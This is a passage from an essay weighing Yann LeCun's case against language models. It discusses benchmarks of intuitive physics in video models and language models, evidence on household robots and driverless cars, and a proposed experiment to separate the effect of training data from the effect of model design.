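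A lawyer who asks whether an unusual contract is fair gets no such response, and neither does a manager choosing a strategy for a new market. There is much less evidence about such unfamiliar problems, partly because answers to them are hard to mark. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which uses a simulator to check each step, may not work in less structured subjects.

The available evidence, such as METR's November 2026 update, suggests that models are weaker on work requiring judgement, as LeCun would expect. It doesn't show that the weakness is permanent, but developers can't remove it just by adding a code interpreter, because someone still has to decide what a good answer is.

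## Predicting the physical world

Predictions about physical events are easy to check. A camera can record whether a cup falls off a table, and every video contains the answers to thousands of such predictions, whereas no program can decide whether a contract is fair. LeCun still expects language models to predict physical events badly, and he now rests most of his case on this. Nam reports that LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours.

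A robot can fail for other reasons, such as a clumsy gripper, so researchers have also tested the underlying ability to predict what will happen next in a simple scene.

### Measuring a model's surprise

In a violation-of-expectation test, psychologists show a baby two events, one possible and one impossible, and time how long the baby looks at each. In the possible event, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side. In the impossible one, it never comes out. If babies look longer at the impossible event, they presumably expected the ball to go on existing.

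Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues (2025) gave the test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They measured the model's "surprise" as the distance between the representation it predicted for a video's next frames and the representation of the actual frames. V-JEPA got a pair of videos right if its surprise was greater for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

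V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on a set of videos called IntPhys, 66 per cent on a second set and 62 per cent on a third. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than an untrained network. The same was true of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-7B, two multimodal language models, which accept images and video as well as text.

V-JEPA also needed little variety in its training video. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored over 70 per cent on every property in IntPhys, although those hours were repeated until the network had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video.

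These results favour LeCun's design, but V-JEPA had clear weaknesses. It was good at detecting when an object vanished or changed shape, but on the second set of videos it was not significantly better than an untrained network at detecting when objects changed colour, passed through each other or collided wrongly.

The comparison with language models is also indirect because they output only text. The team had to show them both videos and ask which was impossible. A model could fail by misreading a video, even if it had learned that balls don't vanish. Garrido and colleagues say that their results don't rule out language models or pixel predictors learning intuitive physics.

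### Harder scenes

Several of the same researchers then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses realistic scenes in which the camera may move and objects stay hidden for longer. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way. The ball can carry straight on only if there is no brick, so a model can't succeed by learning that one kind of motion is always impossible.

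| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | Video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% |

V-JEPA 2 scored highest of the models on IntPhys 2, but its lead over Gemini means little. Bordes and colleagues report each model's best run, often out of about a dozen, and on a separate set of 344 videos the two models scored 56.4 and 56.1 per cent, while people scored 92.4. LeCun's design, which had almost solved the easy test, scored close to chance on the hard one. Bordes and colleagues think memory is part of the problem, because a model that processes a few seconds of video at a time may lose track of an object that stays hidden for longer.

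The Cosmos result on the original IntPhys is awkward for LeCun because Cosmos, a video generator, came within two points of V-JEPA 2. He expects such systems to waste resources predicting details such as carpets and leaves. He could reply that Cosmos predicts a compressed version of each frame instead of raw pixels. But its developers designed the compression to let software rebuild the picture, so it keeps much of the detail that JEPA is meant to discard.

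#### Whether the surprise comes from the impossible event

A model's prediction error may be higher for a physically impossible video than for a possible one for reasons unrelated to the violation. If a ball vanishes on the left of the picture but the error rises on the right, a correct score is weak evidence that the model understands physics. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) therefore measured the error only at the place and time of the violation. With this change, the score of a small V-JEPA trained on video from children's head cameras fell from about 80 per cent to 54 on tests of whether objects move continuously. The score of a much larger one trained on internet video rose from about 68 to 73. The larger model's success therefore looks genuine, but scores based on whole videos can greatly overstate a weak model's ability.

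To look for knowledge that the surprise score might miss, other researchers train a simple classifier to tell possible from impossible videos using only a network's representations. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) found about 58 per cent accuracy for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) compared several video generators with networks of V-JEPA's kind; all scored between about 55 and 68 per cent, and neither kind was clearly ahead. This counts against LeCun's view that training a network to generate video gives it poor representations, at least for this purpose.

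### Telling two nearly identical scenes apart

Bordes and colleagues tested language models that are now well out of date. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on pairs of almost identical pictures. In one picture, a box sticks out over the edge of a table but will stay put. In the other, it sticks out a few millimetres further and will fall. A system gets a pair right only if it predicts both outcomes correctly, so random guessing scores 25 per cent, and a system that always predicts a fall scores zero.

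The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, gave the pictures to 11 video generators and had other models judge what happened in the videos. The best, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, got 31.3 per cent of the realistic pairs right. None got more than 5.3 per cent of the simulated pairs right. The generators usually showed the same outcome for both pictures in a pair, and larger or newer versions were only slightly better.

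Gemini 4 Argon, a multimodal language model, did far better when it answered in words. In a stricter test, Luo and colleagues moved objects gradually past the tipping point and had the model judge each position separately.

| System | Realistic pairs | Single pictures around the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Best video generator | 31.3% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, answering directly | 87.3% | 74.2% |
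| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring the picture with code | 93.3% | Over 99% |

Argon's direct answers were worst near the tipping point, where it tended to predict a fall too early. Code fixed almost all of these errors, because the program could measure how far the box stuck out. Adding a physics simulator made almost no further difference.

The generators' main problem was choosing the outcome. When the prompt stated the outcome, the best generator's average over realistic and simulated pairs rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent. This supports LeCun's complaint about generating pixels, since a generator can learn to draw a convincing fall without learning when things fall. *SPAR* (2026) describes other tests that compare a generated video with a recording of the real event or rate its physical common sense. A generator can score well on such ratings by drawing a realistic fall in a scene where nothing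 should fall.

But Argon's result weakens his claim that language models can't predict the consequences of physical events. It doesn't refute his claim about text alone, because Argon must also have trained on images. The test itself also warrants caution, because only 59 of the 300 pictures in the realistic pairs came from footage with a recorded outcome. The rest were edited photographs or staged synthetic images.

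No JEPA took part, which is a pity, because the outcome depends on a few millimetres that JEPA's encoder might discard as unimportant.

#### When the picture doesn't contain the answer

Language models do best when the important quantities are stated or easy to measure. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) finds that they score close to the maximum on leading benchmarks of written physics problems once experts correct the marking. They do worse when they have to find the quantities themselves. In *PhysMent* (2026), models could run experiments in a simulator before answering, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7 per cent. The main difficulty was using the simulator precisely over several steps, not the physics concepts.

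A still picture can't show some properties, such as how slippery a block is, so a viewer has to work them out from how objects move. *PhysMind* (2026) reports results on pairs of videos in which the objects start in the same place but a hidden property changes the outcome. GPT-5.5 got 22.4 per cent of the pairs right, slightly below the 22.9 per cent for random guessing. The PhysMind system, which turns the video into a runnable simulation, got only 27.1 per cent.

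This result fits LeCun's account better than the box does. He argues that people learn such things by watching, and GPT-5.5, though good at written physics, could not learn how slippery a block was from a video of it. But GPT-5.5 dates from spring 2026, and its successors may not have the same weakness.

### Robots and driverless cars

LeCun's practical examples combine the claims that machines can't do a task at all, that they can't learn it from little experience, and that they can't handle rare situations. A driverless taxi could drive well every day even though it needed far more practice than a teenager. A robot could learn to fold a towel from one demonstration but still drop a wet one.

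#### Household robots

Many developers now build robots around vision-language-action models. They take a network already trained on text and images and train it further to turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of driverless cars, said in September 2026 that new robots could handle laundry and load dishes but were "not perfect yet", according to Việt Nam News' *Google X founder sees physical AI reshaping industries and labour*. Such reports make it harder to claim that robots can't do chores at all.

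Reliability remains a problem. In October 2026 Quentin Garrido, who now works at AMI Labs, described research in which robots succeeded at 70 per cent of their tasks, as 김 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*. At that rate, a robot given five separate chores would complete all of them only 17 per cent of the time.

Garrido proposed joining world models to vision-language-action models, so that the former predict the results of actions and the latter choose movements quickly. The proposal comes from LeCun's own company, even though it includes a network descended from language models as a useful component.

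Some evidence also suggests that robots can learn quickly. Koetsier's *Yann LeCun Got $1 Billion For World Model AI* describes a method from Imperial College London that taught robots up to 1,000 tasks in less than a day, some from a single human demonstration. The method splits actions into reusable pieces, so it works without a giant model. But even one demonstration is more than the 10-year-old in LeCun's example needs. In his April 2026 lecture slides, published by French Tech Journal (2026), LeCun says the child can clear the table and fill the dishwasher the first time someone asks.

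A fair test of that claim would put a robot in a home it had never been in and give it chores chosen only after its training ended. The testers would allow no demonstrations and count breakages as well as successes.

#### Cars

LeCun is right that no car has reached Level 5, the industry's term for driving anywhere and in any conditions a person could manage. Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, but only in areas the company has selected. They show that a machine can do a large part of the task.

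They don't show that it can learn the task as quickly as a person. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) contrasted a teenager's 20 hours of practice with the millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials that driving systems used.

But the figure of 20 hours for a teenager learning to drive leaves out roughly 90,000 waking hours already spent watching things move. LeCun himself argues that this earlier learning makes the driving lessons short. A developer can likewise credit pretraining when a large network needs only a little driving data. A fair comparison would count both the earlier learning and the driving training for the teenager and the network.

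Rare situations are the hardest to assess. Thrun said it would be "disastrous" if a Waymo mistook a red light for a green one, and he pointed to the company's safety record. He is not a neutral judge, because his work led to Waymo. He distinguished the published safety estimates from his own more optimistic view.

Fatal crashes are so rare that it takes a long time to show that a driverless fleet has fewer of them than human drivers do. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower. That result would apply only to the roads and weather in which the fleet had driven, and would be little evidence of how safely it would drive through a snowstorm in a city it had never visited.

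### Whether more video would be enough

Critics can accept that text leaves out a lot and still reject LeCun's conclusion, because developers can train the same kind of network on video, simulations and recordings of robots. *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026) describes a Harvard system that uses video to predict the result of a robot's action before the robot moves.

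LeCun replies that most of what a camera records is unpredictable, so a network that has to predict all of it will learn the wrong things. The Flip Test gives this reply some support, because the generators it tested had trained on huge amounts of video and still missed what decided the outcome. The Cosmos result on the original IntPhys is evidence against it.

Developers may be able to combine LeCun's approach with vision-language models. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* includes VLA-JEPA, a robot model built on a small vision-language model. During training, VLA-JEPA also predicts the representation of upcoming frames from its own actions. Its developers remove the predictor before deployment, so it doesn't slow the robot down. This uses LeCun's method of learning but not his method of planning, because the deployed robot has no world model for comparing possible actions.

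#### An experiment that would separate data from design

Most comparisons so far can't settle the argument because the models differ in several ways at once. V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos, for example, differ in training data, size and design.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and compared it with a VideoMAE model that others had trained on the same collection. On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA scored 50 per cent and VideoMAE 53. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of mostly internet video, scored 52. All these scores are close to guessing, so the experiment can't show which design is better. It suggests that neither more video nor more childlike video is enough by itself, although 472 hours is only about 3 per cent of what LeCun says a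 four-year-old has seen.

A better experiment would train a pixel predictor and a JEPA of the same size on the same video, with the same computing power, then repeat this with ten and a hundred times as much video. Researchers would test both on new scenes, using the same kind of classifier to read out their predictions. Raw surprise scores would be a poor comparison, because the unpredictable motion of leaves could dominate a pixel predictor's score even if it predicted the ball's position correctly. The scores below are invented to show what the results could mean.

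| Pixel predictor, as video increases | JEPA, as video increases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, 70%, 85% | 55%, 70%, 85% | Both lacked data |
| 55%, 57%, 58% | 55%, 70%, 85% | Predicting pixels is the wrong design |
| 52%, 53%, 54% | 52%, 53%, 54% | Both lack something else |

In the last case, the missing ingredient might be action, since a network trained on video can't push a cup and see it slide, as a child can. Su and colleagues suspect this matters, and Garrido and colleagues suggest it as a possible explanation for V-JEPA's trouble with collisions. Researchers could test it by retraining both networks on the same video, adding a record of how the person or robot holding the camera moved.
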